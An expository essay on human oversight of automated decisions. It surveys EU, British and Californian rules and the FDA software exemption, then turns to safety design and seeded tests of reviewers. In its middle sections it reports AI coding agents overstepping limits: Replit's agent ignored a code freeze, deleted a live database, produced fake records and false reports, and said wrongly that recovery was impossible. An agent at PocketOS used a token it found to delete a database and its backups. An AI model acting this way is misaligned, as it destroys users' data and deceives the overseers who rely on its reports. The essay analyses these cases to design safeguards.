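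European data protection authorities tried to prevent nominal oversight with guidelines they adopted in 2018, under which a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Nominal oversight is still hard for regulators to prove. Chiodo and colleagues point out that an organisation can ask a person many pointless questions, or ignore the answers, and still appear to involve them.

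In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused her credit, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody would owe the woman an explanation under these rules. SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated, would not count as making the decision, and the lender that made it did not have that information.

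After SCHUFA, an organisation can't rely simply on having a human at the last step. But the court did not specify how much a decision must depend on a score to draw "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads to refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan. That suggests lenders depend on the score but doesn't prove it, for the same reason that a low override rate doesn't prove carelessness. A lender who independently studied every applicant's income and debts might also refuse nearly everyone with a poor score.

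### British and Californian tests of human involvement

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law and makes the test whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. California's privacy regulator also set a test in 2025, defining the technology it regulates as technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

| | What a reviewer must do for the decision to fall outside the rules | What the person affected may lose |
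|---|---|---|
| EU | Have authority and competence to change the decision and consider all relevant data (guidelines); not draw strongly on an automated score (SCHUFA) | Protection from a solely automated decision, and the rights to human intervention and to contest it |
| Britain | Be meaningfully involved, taking into account how far profiling produced the decision; ministers can specify what counts | The rights to information about the decision, to respond, to human intervention and to contest it |
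| California | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Advance notice, an explanation on request and, with exceptions, the right to opt out |

California's test is the most concrete. It covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power, and a reviewer who never opens the file would fail it. But during drafting the regulator narrowed its rules from software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision to only software that a business uses without the required human involvement. Businesses that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

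The difference between the tests would matter for a loan officer who understands a credit score, reads the applicant's payslips and has the authority to approve the loan, but follows the score nearly every time. In California, the decision would probably fall outside the rules, because the officer has done what they require. In the EU, the customer could argue that the officer drew strongly on the score. A British court would have to consider how much the score contributed, but the act does not make that decisive.

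Britain's new act also changed what a company gains from adding a nominal reviewer. Companies may now generally make significant decisions without human involvement, though strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A lender therefore has less need of a nominal reviewer to make its automated decisions lawful, but it can still use one to avoid the duties to explain its decisions and hear objections.

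None of the three tests sets a minimum time for the review or requires evidence that reviewers catch errors. A company could meet California's conditions with trained, authorised employees who analyse every file but miss most of the wrong decisions.

### Clinical software that a doctor can check

American law makes a similar distinction for medical software. The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device and may require a review before it is sold. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. To be exempt, the software must work with medical information, not analyse medical images or signals, and support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

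The last condition gives the doctor a safety role that the regulator would otherwise partly fill. So that the doctor can check the software independently, the FDA's guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language how it reaches its recommendations, what data they used and how well it performed in tests. It also recommends that they show what is missing from the patient's record. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the doctor would not have time to check it.

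In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance. It had previously held that software must offer a list of options to fall outside the device rules. It now says that it does not intend to enforce those rules if software gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In the terms of Chiodo and colleagues, this can turn an endpoint action, where the doctor picks an option, into trivial monitoring, where the doctor accepts or rejects one. The change is sensible where only one treatment really is appropriate, since adding inferior options would not help anyone. But the software may be wrong about that, and a doctor who sees no alternatives has one less prompt to think of them.

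The exemption also depends on whether a doctor can review the basis, even if the doctor never does. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists, although they could see the images. Image software doesn't qualify for the exemption, but the experiment is a reason to doubt that professionals will judge independently just because they can.

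Htin raises the harder problem of software that detects patterns no human can see. Verifying its output would be beyond a doctor's senses. As written, the American exemption handles this case well, because it excludes recommendations whose basis nobody can review.

### Do the exemptions rightly favour human judgement?

Defenders of these exemptions can reply that the law should treat human decisions differently. A loan officer can listen to an applicant whose income fell because of illness and recognise that the score is out of date. If the rules covered every decision that involved a computer, they would cover nearly all office work. Organisations would also have less reason to keep people involved if the same rules applied either way.

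This is a good reason to exempt decisions that people really make, but not to exempt a decision just because someone was present. Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn lawmakers against assuming that adding a human to a machine combines the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A combined system can also have weaknesses that neither part has alone, such as automation bias.

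Crootof and colleagues' list of roles helps to distinguish what an exemption might protect. A loan officer may protect an applicant's dignity or justify a refusal without being able to recalculate the score. The list also includes people who connect users to a system, and "stand-ins", who serve as proof that something has been done or that human values have had a place in the process. A stand-in may satisfy a rule that requires only human involvement. But if the rule exists to correct wrong decisions, the stand-in takes away the applicant's right to challenge the score without providing another way to correct it.

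Companies might prefer a nominal reviewer because real oversight costs more. A hypothetical lender, for example, handles 100,000 applications a year and pays reviewers £20 an hour.

| Arrangement | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| An employee spends 10 seconds confirming each result | 278 | £5,600 |
| The software decides alone, and staff spend an hour on each of the 3,000 results that customers contest | 3,000 | £60,000 |
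| An employee spends 15 minutes reviewing each application | 25,000 | £500,000 |

If a regulator can't tell a 10-second confirmation from a 15-minute review, the exemption rewards the lender for choosing the cheapest arrangement. Customers would probably be better off if the software decided alone, because the 3,000 who object would at least get an hour of someone's attention.

Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring organisations that claim the exemption to record how long reviewers spend on each case, what they look at besides the computed result, and how often they catch errors planted in test cases. Regulators could also keep the right to contest a decision whether or not a person took part in it. The lender would then gain nothing from the 10-second click, but an employee who studied the application could still prevent some wrong refusals before the customer had to complain.

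## Designing systems that stay safe without a human rescue

An organisation that stops relying on a nominal overseer needs something else to prevent the harm. Safety engineers look for it in roughly this order:

1. List the hazards.
2. Remove the ones that can be removed.
3. Add automatic protection against the rest.
4. Define a safe state and what triggers it.
5. Limit the conditions in which people may use the system.
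6. Give a person only what remains, with a cue, an action and a time budget.

Removing a hazard comes first because nobody then has to catch it. Automatic protection comes next. It can fail, but engineers can test it thousands of times, and boredom doesn't affect it. Human oversight comes last because a safety analysis can credit a person with only a modest reduction in risk. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), also has a clause on a "hierarchy of risk control", followed by one on evaluating the residual risk. The draft would require companies to set criteria for acceptable risk but would let them choose the levels.

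### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies, according to SaaStr. The data were real but the app was only a demo, and Lemkin said he had lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

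Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated his instructions to the agent eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that he had also told it not to proceed without his approval. He was only nominally in the loop, because the approval requirement was just another instruction and nothing in Replit's software made the agent wait for his approval.

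At the time, Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. After the deletion, the agent wrote that restoring the data was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's documentation already described how to undo database changes, as The Stack noted, but the agent had no access to that documentation.

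Newer agents follow instructions better, but the 384 runs in which Yang and colleagues saw no violation of stated limits don't rule out a rate of about one violation in 130 runs. If the rate were that high, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no violations in 384 runs, since $(129/130)^{384} \approx 0.05$. At that rate, a developer who starts ten tasks a day would see a violation about every two weeks. Instructions are useful, but a designer who needs a hard limit has to remove the agent's ability to perform the action.

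### The six steps for a coding agent

Suppose an online shop lets an agent like Replit's maintain its website. The shop's database holds 50,000 customer accounts and receives 200 orders a day.

The shop can list the hazards by starting with what the agent can access. Through the database, the agent could delete records, fill them with wrong values, copy them to a public place, or break the website by changing the database's structure. In a hazard analysis of Lemkin's app, the only protection listed against deleting live records would have been an instruction telling the agent not to do it.

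Replit removed most of that hazard by giving each app two databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works on a development database. It can read a copy of the production database, which holds the live data, but cannot modify the original, so a mistaken command to delete everything now destroys test data.

Changes still have to reach the live website. In the first version of the new design, developers had to move them into production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Now Replit applies structural changes when the user publishes a new version. If the agent has deleted a column of phone numbers in development, publishing deletes the customers' phone numbers from the live database. The shop no longer has to worry about every command the agent runs, but it must protect the publishing step.

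Replit now flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the new version on a copy of the production database, and waits for approval before publishing. The shop could go further by making the trial an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action until a condition holds. The publish button would then stay disabled until the new version passed its tests on the copy.

In the shop's safe state, the website runs the last version that worked, the agent is cut off from production, and customers can still place orders. A failed test, a missing backup or a change that would remove more than 500 accounts could trigger this state. The shop also has to make sure that stopping halfway through doesn't leave the data half converted. Databases can prevent this by treating a group of changes as one transaction, which they either complete or undo as a whole.

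Some failures also disable whatever is supposed to trigger the safe state. If an agent's access expires every hour unless a monitoring program renews it, the agent loses access even if the monitor crashes. An automated car that stops when its driver does not respond works the same way.

The conditions of use should include whatever the protections depend on. Replit keeps a continuous history of the production database, so users can restore it to any second of the past seven days. But users can shorten that period or switch the history off. The shop could block publishing whenever the history is off. It should also keep passwords for outside databases away from the agent, since Replit promises only that the agent can't modify Replit's own production database.

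A person still has to decide mostly what the shop wants. If the agent renames the column "phone" to "mobile", the software may be unable to tell whether the column was renamed or was deleted and a new one added. Replit asks the user, and drops the data unless the user confirms the rename. An employee who knows what the column is for can answer easily, and has no deadline because publishing waits for the answer. A safer design would also keep the old column for a while in case the employee got it wrong.

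Wrong values are harder to spot. Suppose the new version records some prices incorrectly. The shop could have an employee compare each day's orders with the payment company's list, which the agent can't change. If the two differ, the employee has seven days to restore the database. But restoring after three days would also erase about 600 newer orders, and Replit's users can't undo a restore. The written procedure therefore has to tell the employee to save the new orders first.

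### What each protection contains

In April 2026, another agent destroyed a production database by a route its user had not intended. The agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. It deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

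PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab explained in a Railway blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem. It found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a delete command. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account.

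*Least privilege* means giving a person or program only the access a task needs. This limits the damage when an agent does something outside its task. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab admitted that the company had made it easiest to create one with more access than necessary. The case also shows why designers have to check which credentials an agent can find, as well as those it was given.

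*Reversible actions* limit the damage from mistakes that somebody discovers soon afterwards. Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions that customers requested on its website, but it immediately carried out those requested through its programming interface, which agents tend to use. Another customer had lost data through that interface on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window did not apply there. Railway extended the delay to the interface after the PocketOS deletion. A delay can't undo a leak, because nobody can recall data that strangers have already copied.

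*Independent backups* limit the damage when the original data is destroyed, but they must be out of reach of whatever destroyed it. PocketOS's founder complained that the company's backups were on the same storage volume as its live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway recovered the data and says it keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. It now also delays deleting customers' backups.

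Each of these measures has limits that may not be obvious to the user. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked for the same rescue that PocketOS had received. Railway answered that these were "two very different scenarios", because its safeguards applied to the deletion of a whole storage volume. Lemkin's agent had also run its destructive commands against the database itself, so the 48-hour delay might not have saved his data, even though his incident and PocketOS's could both be described as "an agent deleted the database".

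A *hard limit* contains a single action that is too large, for example by rejecting any command that would delete more than 100 accounts. A program can get around this by deleting 100 accounts at a time, so the shop also needs a *rate limit*, which contains harm that builds up over many small actions. If the limit is $r$ accounts per minute and someone can stop the program within $T$ minutes, the loss is at most

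$$L = r \times T$$

With a rate limit of 10 accounts per minute and 15 minutes to respond, the shop can lose at most 150 of its 50,000 accounts. The limit makes a 15-minute response good enough. A rate limit that counted commands would not have helped PocketOS, because one command was enough to do the damage.

For the shop, a complete plan might look like this. It combines features that Replit and Railway offer with some stricter ones.

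| Hazard | Automatic protection | Remaining human task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to delete live records | Agent can only read the production database | None during operation; check the agent's access before first use |
| New version would delete a column of customer data | Interlock requires a successful test on a copy; the old column stays for seven days | When the publishing screen names the column, decide whether the shop still needs it; no deadline |
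| Agent finds a token with wider access | Tokens expire and cover one project; every deletion waits 48 hours | When a deletion notice arrives, cancel it within 48 hours if nobody ordered it |
| Published app deletes accounts by mistake | Limit of 100 accounts per command and 10 per minute; alarm when the app reaches either | When the alarm sounds, switch back to the previous version within 15 minutes |
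| Published app stores wrong prices | Seven-day history that the agent can't alter | Compare orders with the payment company's list every morning; if they differ, save new orders and restore |
| Agent wrongly reports that the data are lost | Restore function works without the agent; a program tests it every week | After any loss, follow the written recovery procedure instead of the agent's advice |

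The shop could add a classifier like the one in Claude Code, but should not rely on it to protect data that a read-only connection could protect.

### Warnings and hard limits at Citigroup

A warning leaves the decision to the person who has just made the mistake. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London received warnings and hard limits in the same window, so their effects can be compared. Two British regulators later fined the bank a total of £61.6 million and published what had happened.

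The trader wanted to sell shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the order, which covered 349 stocks, was worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked a field that normally showed the order's total value. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. A safer design would have stopped when the price was missing.

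Next, a pop-up window listed 711 alerts, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that 65 were hard blocks, which an individual trader could not override. The other 646 were soft blocks, or warnings, and the trader dismissed them all with one click on "Override soft warnings". The warning about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because the price was missing.

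The bank's other controls then had to deal with what was left:

| Measure | Value stopped |
|---|---|
| 646 warnings | None |
| Hard blocks on individual stocks | $248 billion |
| Final confirmation window, which showed a total of $196 billion | None |
| Automatic rejection because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during the sale | $163 billion |
| Two monitoring teams | None |
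| Cancellation by the trader | About $25 billion |

The automatic measures stopped 94% of the order by value. But Citigroup still sold shares worth $1.4 billion, 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

The London desk had no hard limit on the total value of an order. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order before the bank sold any shares. Citigroup added it eleven days after the incident. It also lowered the hard limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

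The length of the list was only one problem with the warnings. The trader also clicked "OK" on the final confirmation window, which was short and showed a total more than 3,000 times too large. Perhaps the trader had got used to confirming orders, or had stopped looking for an error after the earlier check appeared to succeed.

The monitoring teams did no better. One was covering for colleagues on leave and did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When the market fell, its staff called other desks and checked the news to find out why. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

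The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07, about eleven minutes after placing the order, with the help of a separate system that showed the desk's overall risk and contradicted the trader's first source of information. That system should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion but showed a negative one of $800 million, which was growing quickly. The trader cancelled the order three and a half minutes later, after several attempts.

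The trader also had time because Citigroup's software had split the order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, at only about $100 million a minute. The bank used this method to get a price close to the day's average, but here it also worked as a rate limit. If the software had sent the whole order to market at once, the trader would have found the mistake only after the damage was done.

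A hard limit can't replace every warning, because it has to be high enough to allow legitimate orders. If the trader had made the order 50 times too large, it would have come to $2.9 billion, which is below New York's limit. To catch such a mistake, the software could have asked the trader to enter the intended total a second time and blocked the order if the two figures differed. That check would catch even an order twice the intended size, but not one where the trader had the wrong total in mind.

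### Failures that nobody can list

One objection, based on Mitchell and colleagues' argument about flexible agents, is that the first step of this procedure is impossible for a general-purpose AI. Lemkin's agent deleted the database after some of its queries returned no results, a cause that a hazard analyst would have been unlikely to think of.

Designers can limit the consequences of a failure without knowing its cause, as with the chlorine meter at the waterworks' outlet. An analyst only has to list "live records deleted" as a harmful outcome. A read-only database connection prevents it whether the agent misread a request, obeyed malicious instructions in a file or hit a software bug. The list can stay short because a database connection allows only a few kinds of operation, however many ways the agent may go wrong.

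This idea is older than today's agents. In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) looked for limits within which a machine learning system could act freely. Manheim reasoned that such systems need some human involvement because people can mislead them with manipulated inputs and because they may not detect that circumstances have changed. But companies use them largely because they are faster and cheaper than people, and having a person approve each decision would remove that advantage.

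A *safety envelope* is a set of conditions that the system must never leave. Manheim's example is a set of rules for automated cars called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The driving software may do whatever it likes as long as the car could still stop in time if the car ahead braked as hard as physically possible. In a simplified version, both cars travel at speed $v$, the rear car reacts after time $\rho$ and brakes at $b$, and the front car brakes at up to $B$. The gap must then be at least

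$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v^2}{2B}$$

At 30 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second, $b = 6$ m/s² and $B = 8$ m/s², this gives 34 metres. If every car follows all the rules, one can prove that they will never collide. The proof does not depend on how the driving software makes its decisions, so nobody needs to understand how the software fails.

A *circuit breaker* requires less knowledge. Stock exchanges, for example, limit price movements without modeling what causes them. Citigroup's software had a similar control, which suspended sales of a stock once its price moved by a set percentage. But such a threshold guarantees much less, because markets can malfunction without crossing it, and some of the damage has already happened by the time prices cross it.

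Manheim proposed a compromise called a *dynamic safety envelope*, in which software monitors the system's surroundings for changes and people adjust the limits at their own pace. His example is a program that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda. An attacker might change the behaviour of a group of fake accounts so that the program learns to ban innocent users. If other software detects a sudden change in the accounts' behaviour, the program can stop and wait for a review, or stop learning from the new data. A person then decides whether the change is an attack or part of a wider trend, without having to approve every ban.

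Manheim called this a stopgap and knew of no existing system that worked this way. His argument covers machine learning for narrow tasks and leaves out general AI, so applying it to coding agents extends it. It applies best to cases like the shop's database, where ordinary software controls which commands the agent may run and engineers can test that software separately.

### Where limits fall short

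A safety envelope can guarantee safety only if it is based on accurate knowledge of the system and its surroundings. If worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking from 6 to 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 71 metres. A car that keeps 34 metres will obey the rule and still crash when the car ahead brakes at its hardest. Database permissions are much easier to define than road grip, but at PocketOS the actual boundary still differed from the intended one, even though the agent used a valid token and Railway's interface worked as documented.

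Envelopes also work badly when the harm is in an output's content. The Register reported that, before the deletion, Lemkin's agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people and produced false reports. The agent had permission to write data, and limiting the number of records could not have exposed the fake people. A shop can check prices against a payment company's list, but many outputs, such as legal advice or a bridge design, have no such list, so someone who can judge the content still has to look at it.

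Some systems have no safe state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a ventilator that switches itself off may kill the patient. Designers of such systems have to keep the essential function running by other means, such as a second, simpler machine, and shut down only the part that has failed. Boeing's revised flight software stops MCAS from acting when its sensors disagree, and the aircraft flies on. Even where a system can stop, stopping may not undo the harm. Citigroup could cancel its unfilled orders but still had to deal with the $1.4 billion in shares it had already sold.

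Limits also make systems less useful, so whoever sets them is under pressure to loosen them. Citigroup originally suspended sales of a stock when its price moved by 5%. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold to 15% because the pandemic had made markets so volatile. That was a reasonable response to changed conditions, much as Manheim recommended. But nobody reviewed the new threshold for more than two years, and on the day of the mistaken trade it suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that the original 5% threshold would have suspended more. A designer can avoid this by making every loosened limit expire unless someone justifies it again.

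With a read-only connection, the agent can't repair the shop's live database during an outage. Suppose this happens 12 times a year, and each time the shop loses £500 in sales while it waits for an employee. The limit then costs £6,000 a year. If an agent with full access would destroy the database once in 20 years, at a cost of £200,000, the limit prevents an average loss of £10,000 a year and is worth having.

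Suppose the shop lets the agent make repairs but keeps an independent backup, which reduces the cost of a deletion to £5,000. The average loss from deletions falls to £250 a year, and the shop avoids the £6,000 in lost sales. By these figures, making deletions reversible is better than forbidding repairs. The answer would change if write access also let the agent expose customers' data, because a backup can't reverse that.

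## Showing that the remaining human oversight works

The online shop's safety plan still leaves an employee with several tasks, such as switching back to the previous version of the website within 15 minutes of an alarm. Before the shop relies on the employee, it needs evidence that they can do these tasks. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a training certificate or a signature on every decision doesn't measure.

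The right measure depends on the person's task. If the person has to take over when the system fails, the shop can time the takeover in an unannounced drill. If the person has to detect wrong outputs, the shop has to count both the errors they miss and the correct outputs they reject. Gaube and colleagues also describe a more demanding goal, synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either does alone. To show synergy, the shop would need to know how well each does without the other.

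### Catch rates and approval rates

To judge an overseer, a company needs the catch rate and also the false alarm rate, which is the share of safe requests that the overseer wrongly refuses:

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{\text{dangerous requests stopped}}{\text{all dangerous requests}}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{safe requests refused}}{\text{all safe requests}}$$

Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. The table compares four overseers. One has the same 13.6% catch rate as the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

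| Overseer | Dangerous requests stopped | Safe requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every dangerous request, no false alarms | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Catches 13.6%, no false alarms | 1.4 on average | 0 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 10 requests at random | 0.1 on average | 9.9 on average | 99.0% |

The perfect overseer and the one who refuses at random have the same approval rate, and the rates of all four overseers are within one percentage point of each other.

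Whether an overseer reduces harm also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, an overseer who catches 80% of the dangerous ones and refuses 5% of the safe ones stops 8 dangerous requests and about 50 safe ones. If a dangerous request costs the company £5,000 and a wrong refusal costs £20, this overseer saves it about £39,000. If the refusals hold up urgent work and cost £1,000 each, the company loses about £9,500 overall.

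In real work, nobody knows how many dangerous requests there were. A dangerous request that the overseer approved looks like any other approved request until it does damage, and some damage goes unnoticed. Experts could re-examine the approved requests, but in this example they would have to review about a thousand to find at most ten dangerous ones.

### Seeded tests at airports

A seeded test avoids this problem by inserting known errors into normal work and recording how many the overseer catches. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors that Broadbent described in 1964.

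Many airports now do this routinely. Screening software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had added the item. If it had, the screener checks the bag again without it. Hofer and Schwaninger explain that if the screener doesn't respond to an added item in time, a message reports the miss. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

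Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Some projections are much easier to spot than others, so a screener with only a few tests may simply have been lucky. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a number of tests gives a reliability of $r$, then $k$ times as many should give

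$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The airport's data fitted this formula well. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. By the formula, 200 would give 0.82, which meets the minimum of 0.8 that testing experts recommend if a score has consequences for an individual. The average score rose over the four years, which left less room for differences between screeners. In the last six months, it took 189 projections per screener to reach 0.7.

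A reviewer who handles 50 requests a day, one of them a planted test, would need almost five months to complete 100 tests. Anthropic gave each tester only one dangerous command, so its experiment measured the group's catch rate but could not show which testers were careful.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projections also found more real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on projections had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones, so someone who finds 90% of projections will probably find fewer than 90% of real weapons.

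In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes that any executive who reports human oversight as a control should seed errors, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. The company would also have to make sure that any seeded errors the reviewers miss are harmless. Unlike the image of a gun projected onto a baggage X-ray, a false drug dose can hurt someone, so the software would have to withdraw it before it reached a patient.

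### What seeded tests miss

Projections may be easier to find than real weapons because some look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic. Screeners may also come to recognise images that the software reuses. In both cases, they get better at the test without getting better at finding weapons.

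The airport's data didn't include a false alarm rate either. The system recorded only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected, including many they rightly rejected for reasons such as large bottles of liquid. A screener could therefore raise their score by pressing the button more often. Some systems show stored images of whole bags, with and without prohibited items. The airport knows which bags contain prohibited items, so it can count both missed items and false alarms.

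Seeding errors also changes the performance it measures, because it makes errors less rare, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a T among Ls, with a T in only one display in ten. When the researchers added displays that always contained a T, and gave feedback on them, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. This is a good reason to seed errors, but the measured catch rate may hold only while the seeding continues.

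The benefit was limited to targets that appeared in the extra displays. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. If the extra displays contained only one of these letters, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested a reason. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays, but they did not inspect more of each display.

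Searching for letters is much simpler than reviewing an AI agent's code, but the experiments are still a reason not to seed the same few errors repeatedly. Reviewers may learn to look for those errors without getting better at noticing others.

An overall catch rate can also hide a reviewer's weakness on a type of error that the test includes. Suppose 80 of 100 seeded errors are obvious and 20 are subtle. A reviewer who catches all the obvious ones and only five of the subtle ones has a catch rate of 85%, but will miss most real failures if those are usually subtle. A company should therefore measure the catch rate separately for each failure mode where it gives the reviewer safety credit.

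A company can't seed a failure that nobody has thought of, but it can seed a symptom without a cause, such as an unexplained high chlorine reading, or have outsiders invent errors that the reviewers' training did not cover. These tests would give some evidence about how reviewers handle unfamiliar problems, though not about any particular failure. Airports need covert tests for a related reason. Screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no projected image.

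### Doctors and a failing heart-sound classifier

Overseers may also have to notice that a system they have relied on is getting worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 participants. The paper calls them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. They could replay each recording and saw it as a graph.

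The researchers told the participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had set its advice to be right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also paired the sound with a graph from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the advice before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the advice. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think about a case before they can rely on the machine.

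Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who realised the advice was always wrong could have got every case right by choosing the opposite.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who gave their own answer before seeing the advice got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. That gap is less than twice its standard error, so it is only weak evidence that judging first does harm. The first answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so the recordings had not become harder. In the last three blocks, participants who judged first would on average have done better to keep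 their first answers.

The researchers tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves when they should have doubted the system. Participants' confidence in their own answers and their trust in the system fell by similar amounts, but their confidence fell sooner. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96% accurate can easily conclude that the mistakes are their own.

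Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight could count as successful if the person and the system together do better than the system alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. In the first block, the participants did worse than the system's 90%. In the other three, they did better than the system but worse than they would have done without it. By the end, the system was always wrong, so doing better than it was no achievement. A hospital that can choose between a doctor, a system and the two together would want the combination to pass both tests.

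The experiment was small and took place in a laboratory, where participants had no patient to examine and could not order another test. The system deteriorated much faster than most real ones would, and always in the same order. The design also can't separate the effect of the bad advice in the last block from that of the mismatched sound. In practice, malfunctions may be subtler and doctors may be more tired than the participants were.

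*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Physicians decided whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it, and they did not use the information available to them to override the classification. In a second experiment, physicians did not even notice that the treatment had no effect.

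### When judging first has helped

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results for cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some rounds, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In others, participants had to decide first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

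When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 27% of the time with one of the forcing designs. With no AI, they were right 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. They did not significantly change accuracy across all the meals. The three designs did about equally well, so the improvement was not specific to having participants judge first.

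Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can become a formality or make reviewers more attached to a mistaken first view.

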